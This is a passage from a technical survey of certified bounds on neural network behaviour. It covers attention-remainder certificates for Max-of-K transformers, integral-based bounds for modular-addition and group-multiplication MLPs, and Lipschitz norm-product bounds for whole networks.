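A bound on the attention remainder is useful only if it helps to prove that the model answers correctly. Gross and colleagues tested whether such bounds help by computing certified accuracy for all 151 copies of the Max-of-K model with 102 different certificates. Replacing the exact query-key matrix with its low-rank part and a good bound on the remainder lowers average certified accuracy from 0.70 to 0.68. Using a linear-time bound instead lowers it to 0.32.

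### From component bounds to accuracy

Suppose the largest number in a sequence is M, and let k be some wrong answer. For the token at position i, let aᵢ be its attention score and vᵢ the amount by which full attention to it would favor logit k over logit M. Let D be the amount by which the direct path favors k. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the model ranks k above M when

D + (Σ e^aᵢ vᵢ) / (Σ e^aᵢ) > 0.

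Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ e^aᵢ (vᵢ + D) > 0.

Once the last token is fixed, each term depends only on the token at its own position. In the sequence (10, 25, 40, 7), either 10 or 25 has the larger term, so replacing both with that number cannot lower the sum. So if the model is right on (10, 10, 40, 7) and (25, 25, 40, 7), it must be right on the original sequence.

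The cubic certificate uses this argument, so it only has to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one other. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 7, and the other three positions hold one 40 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. If the model passes the check for 38 of the 40 smaller numbers, the certificate counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 of these sequences as correct. The certified accuracy is the sum of all such counts divided by 64⁴. Gross's talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the number of cases as about a million, compared with 16.8 million for checking every sequence.

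The sub-cubic certificates reduce this to about 65,000 cases by not checking the third number separately. They assume that all the smaller numbers are at least some distance g below M, and then take the worst case for each component:

- m is the smallest lead of the right logit when the head attends only to M.
- w is the most that attention to a smaller number can favor a wrong logit.
- s is the most that the direct path and the position effects can favor a wrong logit.
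- α is the smallest share of attention that M can receive.

The certificate accepts the case if αm > (1 − α)w + s. The bound on the attention remainder affects α, since a larger possible error in the scores reduces the guaranteed share for M.

In a rough calculation for the main model, typical values are m = 7 and w = 43, so M needs 86 percent of the attention even with s = 0. If the other three tokens have equal scores, that requires a score lead of 2.9, or three token steps. A remainder bound of 7.94, divided by √32, adds 1.4 to the required lead and raises the distance to four steps. In about 83 percent of sequences, every smaller number is at least that far below the maximum. With the recursive bound of 97, the distance is 17 steps and the share is 32 percent. These estimates are close to the actual results of 0.78 for the main model with the tighter kind of bound and an average of 0.316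 with the recursive kind.

The certificate counts every sequence with a closer rival as wrong, although the model usually answers it correctly. In the main model, the distances are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them counts about 6.9 percent of sequences as wrong. Finding the best distances by the obvious method takes longer than running the model on every input, but the certificate needs only a table of distances and a check that each one works.

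### The results

The 102 certificates are the exhaustive check, the cubic certificate and 100 sub-cubic ones. Each sub-cubic certificate combines one of ten treatments of the attention remainder with one of five treatments of the direct path, with or without the mean-plus-difference method described below. Gross and colleagues counted arithmetic operations by running the code on dummy matrices that stored only their shapes.

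The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the 151 models. "Linear-time" refers only to the query-key remainder. The paper calls the certificates with this label quadratic because their computation time for the remainder is proportional to the vocabulary size times the vector length.

| Certificate | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ |
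| Cubic | 0.953 ± 0.009 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic, all matrices multiplied out | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ |
| The same without mean-plus-difference | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank query-key | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² |
| Low-rank query-key, "SVD only" | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct path, "SVD only" | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |
| Both low-rank | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 2²¹ |
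| Linear-time query-key | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ |
| Linear-time query-key, low-rank direct path | 0.283 ± 0.036 | 2²¹ |

The paper's appendix gives slightly lower averages for some of these certificates, such as 0.661 instead of 0.675 for the low-rank query-key matrix.

Certified accuracy falls by a quarter from the cubic certificate to the sub-cubic one, which still uses every matrix in full. That loss comes from combining worst cases that no single sequence can produce together, not from any norm. Splitting off the low-rank part of the query-key matrix then lowers certified accuracy by less than 0.03, and switching to a linear-time bound on the remainder lowers it by a further 0.36.

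The later steps don't reduce computation in a model this small. The low-rank query-key certificate takes about twice as many operations as the sub-cubic one (4 million instead of 2 million). Its advantage would be that the number of operations for the query-key part grows more slowly with the vocabulary.

The case for certificates is much stronger for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, most of them on sequences of five, ten or twenty numbers drawn from the same 64. Checking every sequence of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took, while the cubic certificate finishes in under two minutes.

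| Numbers in a sequence | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Without mean-plus-difference | Low-rank query-key | Linear-time query-key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.349 | 0.675 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 | 0.682 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.392 |
| 20 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 | 0.547 | 0.322 |

### The mean-plus-difference method

The largest single improvement among the sub-cubic certificates comes from using the direct path's average over all last tokens as the summary in the earlier summary bound. The certificate adds this average to the value-output path's contribution before taking the worst case, and bounds only the deviations from the average separately. This works well when the direct path depends little on the last token.

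Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B. For every last token, the direct path favors A over the right answer by 5 and B by 0, each to within 0.5. The value-output path puts the right answer ahead of A by 10 and ahead of B by 4. Taking the worst case of each path separately combines the direct path's 5.5 in favor of A with the value-output path's lead of 4 over B, so a wrong answer could be ahead by 1.5. If the direct path's average is first added to the value-output path, the right answer leads A by 5 and B by 4, and subtracting the remaining 0.5 leaves a lead of at least 3.5.

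In the trained models, the direct path mostly gives larger numbers a small advantage, whatever the last token is. Gross and colleagues found that replacing each row of the direct-path matrix with the average row hardly changes the certificate. They treat attention to the largest number in the same way, averaging it over the last token and bounding the deviations.

For sequences of four, the method doubles certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations. The gain shrinks to 0.135 for sequences of ten and 0.075 for twenty.

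### What the "SVD only" rows measure

Bounding the query-key remainder by its spectral norm probably accounts for only a small part of the drop in certified accuracy from 0.675 to 0.284 shown in the table.

In the appendix, "svd" refers to a method that bounds the attention remainder's row difference by √2 times its largest singular value. The paper does not define "SVD only", but its line of best fit for the "svd" method gives a certified accuracy of about 0.56 at the average singular-value ratio of 620, twice the figure in the table. The most likely explanation is that "SVD only" also leaves out the mean-plus-difference method. The fair comparison would then be with the sub-cubic certificate without that method, which achieves 0.349, so using the norm would lower certified accuracy by about 0.07. The results for longer sequences are consistent with this explanation, as "SVD only" is 0.07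 lower for sequences of five and ten and 0.055 lower for twenty. An earlier version of the results in Gross's talk also compares "via SVD", with certified accuracies of 28–33 percent, to averaging, with 49–55 percent.

A loss of this size makes sense, because a token step is large enough to absorb much of the spectral norm's overestimate.

For the direct path, a certified accuracy of 0.0000034 amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are almost certainly sequences that repeat one number four times, which the certificate can check without a worst case for the direct path. There are 64 such sequences, and the average model does not reliably copy about seven of the smallest numbers, which leaves about 57. So the certificate almost certainly proves nothing about any other sequence.

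The appendix lists no pure norm bound for the direct path, so it is unclear which calculation produced this figure. A spectral norm bound on the whole path could explain it. The entries of this 64-by-64 matrix have an average size of 2.5, so its Frobenius norm is at least 160. Its rank is at most 32, so its spectral norm is at least 160/√32 ≈ 28. The resulting bound on the row difference is at least 40, while the value-output path puts the right logit ahead by only 22 on average. A norm bound on a component that hardly affects the answers can therefore make a certificate vacuous.

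### Does a larger singular-value ratio give a tighter certificate?

Gross and colleagues plotted each model's certified accuracy, divided by its true accuracy, against the ratio of the two largest singular values of its query-key matrix. For the "svd" method the best-fitting line is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the line accounts for 41 percent of the variation between models. They take this as evidence that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds even when the length of the proof is the same. The more nearly the matrix has rank one, the more faithful it is to describe the head by its dominant direction alone.

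Much of this relation follows from how the certificate works. The largest singular value varies by 5 percent across the models and the second by 21 percent, so differences in the ratio mostly reflect the second. The second singular value is also the remainder's spectral norm, which the "svd" method uses directly. Raising the ratio from 490 to 750, one standard deviation either side of the average, lowers the remainder bound from about 22.5 to 14.7. This reduces the required gap between the numbers by about one token step, which lets the certificate cover roughly 5 percent more sequences. The fitted line predicts a rise of 0.052 in certified accuracy.

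The correlation confirms that the arithmetic of the split bound affects the final certified accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a general link between understanding a model and the tightness of its bound, because different random seeds also change the other components, which may vary along with the ratio. A more direct test would be to shrink the second singular value in a trained model, leave everything else unchanged, and recompute the certificate.

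The line is unreliable for models outside the observed range. At a ratio of 1, where there would be no dominant direction, it still gives a tightness of 0.44. It reaches a tightness of 1 at a ratio of 2,800, even though much of the looseness comes from parts of the certificate that don't depend on the ratio. For the longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, the slope ranges from 0.00007 to 0.00015 and R² from 0.22 to 0.42.

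The pattern reverses across different certificates, where those that use more understanding of the model tend to have worse bounds. They use that understanding to skip calculations, and each skip loses some precision. Gross and colleagues measure how much a certificate leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it would still have to look up if its assumptions about the model's structure were exactly true. The count is about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive check, 2¹⁴ for the cubic certificate and 2¹² for the low-rank query-key certificate. The paper describes the reversal between the two comparisons as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

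*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, treats such certificates as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. It credits Gross and colleagues with showing that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. The results from the 151 models support the claim about tighter bounds most clearly for one method of bounding one matrix. If the score were based on certified accuracy, a loose bound on an unrelated component, such as the direct path, would also lower an explanation's score.

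### Why the value-output path resisted compression

Every sub-cubic certificate in the table still multiplies out the value-output matrix, which takes on the order of n²d operations for n tokens and vectors of length d. Therefore, none of them runs in linear time overall, even if it handles the other components in linear time.

The dominant-direction approach fails here because the path copies numbers. If the head copied every number perfectly and equally strongly, the value-output matrix would be a multiple of the identity, apart from a constant added to each row. An identity matrix has no dominant direction, so the remainder after removing one direction would still contain most of the right answer's lead of 22, and a norm bound on that remainder could not show that the lead is positive.

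The real matrix cannot be an exact multiple of the identity, because the model's vectors have only 32 entries, which limits the matrix's rank to at most 32. A matrix of much lower rank can still copy 64 numbers. For example, one could place the numbers at equally spaced points on a circle and score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and the input's point. This matrix has rank two, and the right answer always scores highest, though its lead over the neighboring numbers is only 0.5 percent of the top score.

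Someone who knew about the circle could prove that this matrix copies correctly without calculating its 4,096 entries. Nobody has found a comparable description of how the trained models arrange their 64 vectors in 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues think this gap partly explains why they could not shorten the proof. They also say it is unclear how to apply the row-difference method to this path, and suggest that a convex-hull algorithm, which works with the outer boundary of a set of points, might do better. Gross listed such a method as work in progress, with a target complexity of nd² for the path.

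### Bounding typical inputs instead

One way to make these certificates less pessimistic is to require good behavior only on typical inputs, rather than on whole groups of inputs. A model trained on sequences of 100 coin tosses could safely rely on seeing between 35 and 65 heads, because fewer than 0.2 percent of sequences fall outside that range. A proof could first show that the model is accurate on the typical inputs, then bound the probability that an input is not typical.

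A sequence of nineteen 62s and one 63 is one natural example of an atypical input for Max-of-K. The 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as any single 62, but only 15 percent of the total, so the model may well answer 62. Random sequences are very unlikely to look like this.

The condition for a wrong answer is already in a convenient form, because it is a sum with one term per position. Write f(x) for the term of a token x, with the largest number, the last number and the wrong answer all fixed. If the n remaining numbers are independent, the Chernoff bound gives, for any λ > 0,

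P(Σ f(xᵢ) > 0) ≤ (average of e^(λf(x)))ⁿ.

f is a known constant for the last number and for copies of the largest, and the calculation includes it separately. Small position effects add a constant to each term. The sum of the bounds over all wrong answers, weighted by how often each combination of largest and last number occurs, is an upper bound on the overall error rate. A computer can search for the best λ, and a poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid.

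Suppose f is −1 for 90 percent of tokens and 2 for the other 10 percent. Some sequences have a positive sum of f, so a certificate that requires every sequence in a group to be correct would count none of the group's sequences. For twenty independent tokens, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a positive sum is 1.8 percent, and the true probability is 0.24 percent. For four tokens, the bound is 45 percent and the true probability is about 5 percent.

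The savings in computation are also greater for long sequences. Covering every combination of last number, largest number, wrong answer and token value takes up to 64⁴ evaluations of the exponential, almost regardless of sequence length. That is no better than checking every sequence of four numbers, but far better than checking every sequence of twenty. The derivation for Max-of-K does not include certified accuracies to compare with those in the tables.

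A typical-set bound is still a proof about average accuracy if the inputs follow the stated distribution, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on specific groups of inputs. The cubic and sub-cubic certificates identify groups on which the model is always right, so one can reweight those groups for a different distribution, and the guarantee holds for them even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The Chernoff calculation assumes independent random numbers, but an adversary could choose the nineteen 62s.

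The method also does not tighten norm bounds on weights. It calculates f from the exact entries of the query-key and value-output matrices, so it replaces the worst case over inputs but still requires multiplying out the matrices.

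## Case studies of MLP layers: modular addition and group multiplication

The certificates for attention split a product of matrices into a dominant piece and a remainder. An MLP layer has a ReLU between its two matrices, so their product can misrepresent what the layer computes. For example, if W_in is the column (1, −1) and W_out is the row (1, 1), their product is zero, and so are all its singular values. But the layer returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|.

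Taking the SVD of each matrix separately is not enough either. Shuffling the columns of W_out leaves its singular values unchanged but gives each neuron another neuron's output weights, which can completely change what the layer computes. A certificate must therefore account for how each neuron's output weights relate to its input weights. Two 2024 studies found such relations in small networks trained on algebra.

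### Modular addition: one frequency per neuron

Yip and colleagues mainly studied a transformer with 512 neurons that receives two numbers a and b and must output (a + b) mod 59. Its attention weights are constant, so each neuron receives the average of f(a) and f(b) for some function f.

For neuron i, this term is approximately proportional to cos(ωa + φᵢ), where ω = 2πk/59. The frequency k is the number of times the cosine repeats as a runs through the 59 numbers, and the phase φᵢ determines where it peaks. The main model uses only the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variance in the input and more than 98 percent in the output weights.

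Each frequency ω places the 59 numbers on a circle, at the points (cos ωa, sin ωa), and a neuron measures a point's position along one direction in that plane. Each neuron therefore depends mostly on a two-dimensional subspace of its 128-dimensional input. With four planes, one per frequency, the matrix of input terms for all numbers and neurons should have about eight large singular values, in nearly equal pairs. The matrix is close to low rank but has no single dominant direction.

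The neuron's output weight for a possible answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + ψᵢ). The output phase ψᵢ is almost exactly twice the input phase φᵢ. For frequency 12, this rule accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the output phases.

### The sum over neurons as an integral

The average of the two input cosines is

½ cos(ωa + φ) + ½ cos(ωb + φ) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

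The first factor is the same for every neuron with this frequency, so its absolute value can move outside the ReLU. Its sign makes no difference to the total over a full circle of phases, because reversing it is equivalent to shifting φ by π, which leaves cos(ωc + 2φ) unchanged. Writing s for ω(a + b)/2, the rest of the group's contribution to the logit for c is

Σ wᵢ ReLU[cos(s + φᵢ)] cos(ωc + 2φᵢ).

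The phases are spread around the whole circle, so this sum approximates an integral over φ from −π to π. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the term as its height. Substituting θ = φ + s turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)). Expanding it gives a sine term, which cancels by symmetry, and a cosine term, which leaves

(2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer. A norm bound on the same sum multiplies the length of the vector of neuron values by the length of the vector of output weights. In these units the bound is 2.2 for every c, more than three times the largest true value, so it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The integral does, because it uses the doubled phase. Shuffling the output phases among the neurons of one frequency would hardly change a norm bound, but it would bring the sum close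 to zero for every answer.

### A Lipschitz bound along one angle

To bound the difference between the sum and the integral, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2, the same split that Combettes and Pesquet use. The linear half integrates to zero. For the other half, the curve under the integral is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(ωc + 2φ),

leaving out the factor of ½. The first factor has a slope of at most 1 and the second a slope of at most 2. The slope of the product still never exceeds 2, because the first factor is steep only where it is small. So h has Lipschitz constant 2, whatever a, b and c are.

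At an angle x inside neuron i's rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. Integrating this over each rectangle and summing bounds the total error. A rectangle of width w centered on its phase contributes w²/2. A second term, Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, accounts for the small departures from exact phase doubling.

Given the widths and phases, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. The constant 2 limits how much the contribution can change from one neuron's phase to the next. A Lipschitz bound on the whole layer would instead have to cover changes in all 128 input dimensions.

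The curve also repeats every half turn, so Yip and colleagues overlay the two halves of the circle, which makes the rectangles narrower. The table gives the results for the main model as fractions of 0.85, the average absolute value of the integral. The last two columns show the two parts of the certified error, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Frequency | True error | Certified error | From the rectangles | From phase mismatch |
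|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

All four bounds are non-vacuous, but they are 11 to 16 times the true errors.

Uneven spacing explains part of the gap. For frequency 12, the average distance between neighboring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. The standard deviation of the distances is 0.049, nearly as large as the average, as it would be for phases placed at random. If the phases were evenly spaced and the rectangles had equal widths, the rectangles would contribute about 0.10 to the certified error instead of 0.54.

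The bound also ignores cancellation. Where the curve rises steadily through a rectangle, the rectangle is too high on one side of the phase and too low on the other. If the phase is in the middle and the curve is straight, the two errors cancel exactly, but the bound adds their magnitudes. Errors from a crowded stretch of the circle can also partly cancel those from a sparse stretch next to it. Yip and colleagues recognize both effects but do not know how to compute them efficiently.

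Chance alone is unlikely to explain how well the errors cancel. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases and matching output phases compute modular addition correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. But 116 equally weighted random phases would typically approximate the integral with an error of about a third of its average size, while the trained network's error is only 5 percent. A short description of how the trained widths and phases fit together better than random ones might tighten the certificate.

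### Other seeds and omitted terms

Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 models have fewer than ten neurons whose main input and output frequencies differ. Of the first 100, only 78 follow the doubled-phase rule closely at every frequency, and only 54 have phases that count as roughly uniform.

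The 100 models contain 358 model-frequency pairs. In 295 of these (82 percent), all the true relative errors are below 0.1. For this group, the median certified error is 0.40, compared with 0.85 from naively assuming that the integral is zero. Both figures are absolute errors. The median relative error is 0.47, close to the best result in the main model. The certified error is smaller than the naive one in 99 percent of the 295 pairs. However, selecting these pairs required the true errors, which Yip and colleagues found by brute force.

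None of these figures is a certified accuracy. They cover only the absolute-value half of the ReLU at each neuron's main frequency. They leave out the linear half, the weaker frequencies, the MLP's bias and the terms that bypass the MLP. Yip and colleagues list bounding the omitted parts as future work.

The omitted terms can help the model produce the correct answer. According to the integral, the correct answer's lead is proportional to |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so it almost disappears for some pairs of inputs. This formula explains 86 percent of the variance in the model's logits, but the formula without that factor explains 98 percent. Yip and colleagues trace the difference to a weaker second frequency, twice the main one in most neurons, which supports the correct answer when the factor is near zero. A certificate that bounded this term only by its size would count it as a possible source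 of errors even when it helps prevent them.

### Group multiplication: structure in the weights

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did obtain certified accuracies for a harder kind of arithmetic, group multiplication. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Their main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. They trained 100 networks, each with a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons, to multiply any of the 14,400 possible pairs of elements x and y.

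Irreducible representations in group multiplication correspond to frequencies in modular addition. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) is the matrix of the product xy, and it is irreducible if it does not break up into smaller representations. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of a circle. For S₅, the networks often learn a representation that uses 4-by-4 matrices.

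Each neuron's input from x is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), and the weights themselves form a 4-by-4 matrix. Wu and colleagues found that this small matrix is close to rank one. In effect, each neuron has a dominant direction, although the full weight matrix does not. Up to scaling, the neuron's weights are

- bᵀρ(x)a for the left input x,
- −aᵀρ(y)b′ for the right input y,
- −bᵀρ(z)b′ for a possible answer z.

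All neurons in a circuit share the same vector a. The vectors b and b′ come from a small set that every ρ(x) permutes. For the 4-by-4 representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors, and the circuit needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs (b, b′). Another 4-by-4 representation of S₅ needs a set of ten vectors and so at least 100 neurons, which fits an earlier finding that networks learn this second representation much less often.

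Changing x or y only reorders the terms in the sum over all pairs. The logit for z therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity element exactly when z is the correct answer. For that answer, ReLU zeroes the terms with b = b′, which would otherwise lower its logit the most. In a network with exactly this structure, the correct logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin on every input, so a single run checks all 14,400 input pairs.

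### From idealized to trained networks

A trained network has this structure only approximately. The certificate builds an idealized network from the proposed values of ρ, a, b and b′, checks that they satisfy the conditions above, and bounds the difference from the real network. Let U be the real output matrix and n the vector of neuron values after ReLU for a given input, and let Ũ and ñ be their idealized versions. The error in any logit is at most

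r(U − Ũ) · ‖n‖ + r(Ũ) · ‖n − ñ‖ + the largest difference between the biases,

where r is the length of a matrix's longest row. Here the idealized network takes the place of the dominant piece, and norms bound only the differences from it.

Suppose the longest row of U − Ũ has length 0.1 and n has length 10, while the longest row of Ũ has length 5 and the neuron values differ by 0.2. With equal biases, no wrong logit can be more than 0.1 × 10 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 higher than in the idealized network. If the correct logit is 0.5 lower than in the idealized network, the certificate accepts the input when the idealized lead is more than 2.5.

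Certified accuracy averages 50.4 percent across the 100 networks, but about half have bounds near 100 percent and most of the rest have bounds of zero. When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found 45 networks that depart from the explanation, either because a varies between neurons or because some pairs (b, b′) are missing. The other 55 have an average certified accuracy of 91.7 percent. For other groups, 48 percent of networks departed from the explanation for S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, and 78 percent for A₅, a subgroup of S₅ with 60 elements. Attempts to bound the cross-entropy loss, which also measures confidence, gave no meaningful results.

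Computing a certificate took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time to find the structure in the weights. With m neurons and a group of size |G|, the certificate takes on the order of m|G|² operations and the exhaustive check m|G|³, so the advantage should grow with group size. But for S₅, m|G|² is still about 40 times the number of weights, because the certificate computes the neuron values for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues also prove a looser bound on the remainder that can be computed in linear time, but the accuracies they report use the slower version.

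### Comparison with earlier explanations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, but they did not explain the ReLU step. In 2024, Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's weights are nearly constant on certain blocks of group elements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues also built a certificate from the coset explanation, but its bounds were vacuous for every network. The explanation leaves much of the weights' structure unspecified, so the certificate must cover the worst case, and the resulting error bound is larger than the correct answer's margin over the others.

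Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a certificate too pessimistically. Their stronger argument concerns the interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support the explanation, such as replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The coset explanation cannot apply to these networks, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no nontrivial subgroups, yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before.

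### What replaces a dominant direction

In both tasks, the low-rank structure is within individual neurons, each of which reads a single plane or has a rank-one coefficient matrix. A certificate also needs a rule linking each neuron's output weights to its input weights, and an arrangement of neurons whose sum has a known value. An SVD of either weight matrix provides neither. The arrangement seems to be the hardest part to establish. All 100 S₅ networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the single-representation and coset patterns in their neurons, but 45 lacked the arrangement the certificate needs.

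The two tasks are also closely related, since addition modulo 59 is a group operation. Later work gives good evidence that the structure within neurons is common in this family. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found single-frequency neurons in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, except in one-layer MLPs without a learned embedding.

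*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports doubled and nearly uniform phases in 512-neuron ReLU networks that add modulo 23. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when ReLU was replaced with the absolute value after training, but fell to 4 percent, about the level of guessing, when it was replaced with a linear function. This supports treating the absolute-value half of ReLU as the essential part of the computation.

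Two results partly explain why training produces this structure. He and colleagues show that when the initial weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned outgrows the others. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost surely leads each neuron to a single representation with rank-one coefficients. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, training on the full multiplication table, and an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the logits are small.

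ReLU has no such guarantee. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that, with positive probability, a single ReLU neuron switches off permanently during training with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. A single neuron cannot learn the task, so the result is only weak evidence about wide networks. Without the guarantee, though, a certificate has to check the structure in the trained weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the representations a network uses vary with the random seed, and that researchers discover which ones only after training.

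The evidence is thinner beyond groups. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies multiplication modulo n, where some numbers have no inverse, and finds that similar patterns within separate classes of inputs explain "a substantial fraction" of a transformer's logits. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar Fourier features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Such features would provide the planes for a certificate, but the certificate would still need the phase rule and the arrangement of neurons. Nobody has a formula comparable to the integral for most of what a language model does. Yip and colleagues describe their analysis as highly labor-intensive and say the approach needs automated tools to be of practical use.

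*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses general-purpose verification software, which does not depend on such a formula, to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

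## Measurements of whole networks: products of layer norms

For a network that nobody has reverse-engineered, the norm product is often the only certificate that is practical to compute, since it needs just one spectral norm per layer. How much it proves depends mainly on how the network was trained. It usually proves nothing about an ordinary network, but it can provide useful certificates for a network trained to keep its norms small.

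### How far the product overshoots

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so measuring how loose an upper bound is requires a lower bound to compare it with. Luo and colleagues note that, for a differentiable function with a single output, the constant equals the greatest length of its gradient over all inputs. The length of the gradient at any one input is therefore a lower bound, and searching for inputs with longer gradients can raise it.

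In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) ran such searches on image classifiers. They trained some normally and others with their own method, GloRo, which penalizes a network when its norm product is too large to certify its answers. The table gives the results for GloRo.

| Images | Norm product | Steepest slope found | Overestimate, at most | Average slope near test images |
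|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 times | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 times | 0.8 |

The true constant lies between the first two numbers in each row, so for these networks the norm product is a good bound.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the norm product is around ten million, while the slopes found near test images average 96. Part of this gap may arise because a network can be much steeper far from any image than near one. But Leino and colleagues report that on ordinary networks, the steepest slope found anywhere can still be orders of magnitude below the product. The search may have missed steeper places, so this is weaker evidence of looseness than the table is of tightness. Scaman and Virmaux estimated AlexNet's steepest slope from above, and their estimate was only about six times smaller than the norm product.

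The outputs of ordinary networks do change quickly with the input, though. Brau and colleagues examine one CIFAR-10 image on an ordinary 56-layer network. The top logit's lead over the next-highest falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so no improvement in the bound could certify the image beyond that distance. The lead's average slope is 146. Since the gap between two outputs can change at most √2 times as fast as the output vector, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2 ≈ 103.

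Syed and Hu call the norm product overly conservative, but their experiments compare only the tighter methods. On digit classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, their best bounds were 17.3 to 19.0, 3 to 8 percent below those from ECLipsE-Fast. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the improvement was 9 percent. These gains are small compared with the effect of training. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), an ordinary digit classifier had a certified Lipschitz bound of 140.6 and 96.5 percent accuracy, while a constrained one had a bound of 9.8 and 97.1 percent accuracy.

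### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, so the product of layer norms cannot bound a transformer that uses it. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) credits the result about attention to a 2021 paper by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih.

The problem comes from the attention scores, which are products of two tokens. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the sequence is 0, R, −R. The first token gives every token a score of zero, so it attends equally to all three and outputs their average, 0. If the first token moves slightly to x, the score for R becomes xR and the score for −R becomes −xR. The average shifts toward R, and at x = 0 the output changes at a rate of

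(1 + 2R²)/3

per unit of x. The rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, no single number bounds the rate.

Limiting the size of the tokens restores a bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, prove one for attention that divides its scores by the vector length d instead of the usual √d. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its ordinary length divided by √d, and a sequence by its largest token. If q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, the Lipschitz bound is

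max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

A small change to the input changes the values being averaged, which moves the output by at most ‖Δv‖ because the weights sum to 1. It also changes the weights by at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖, which affects the output in proportion to the size of the values. The bound is 1 when all the vectors have RMS at most 1, and 100 when their RMS can reach 10.

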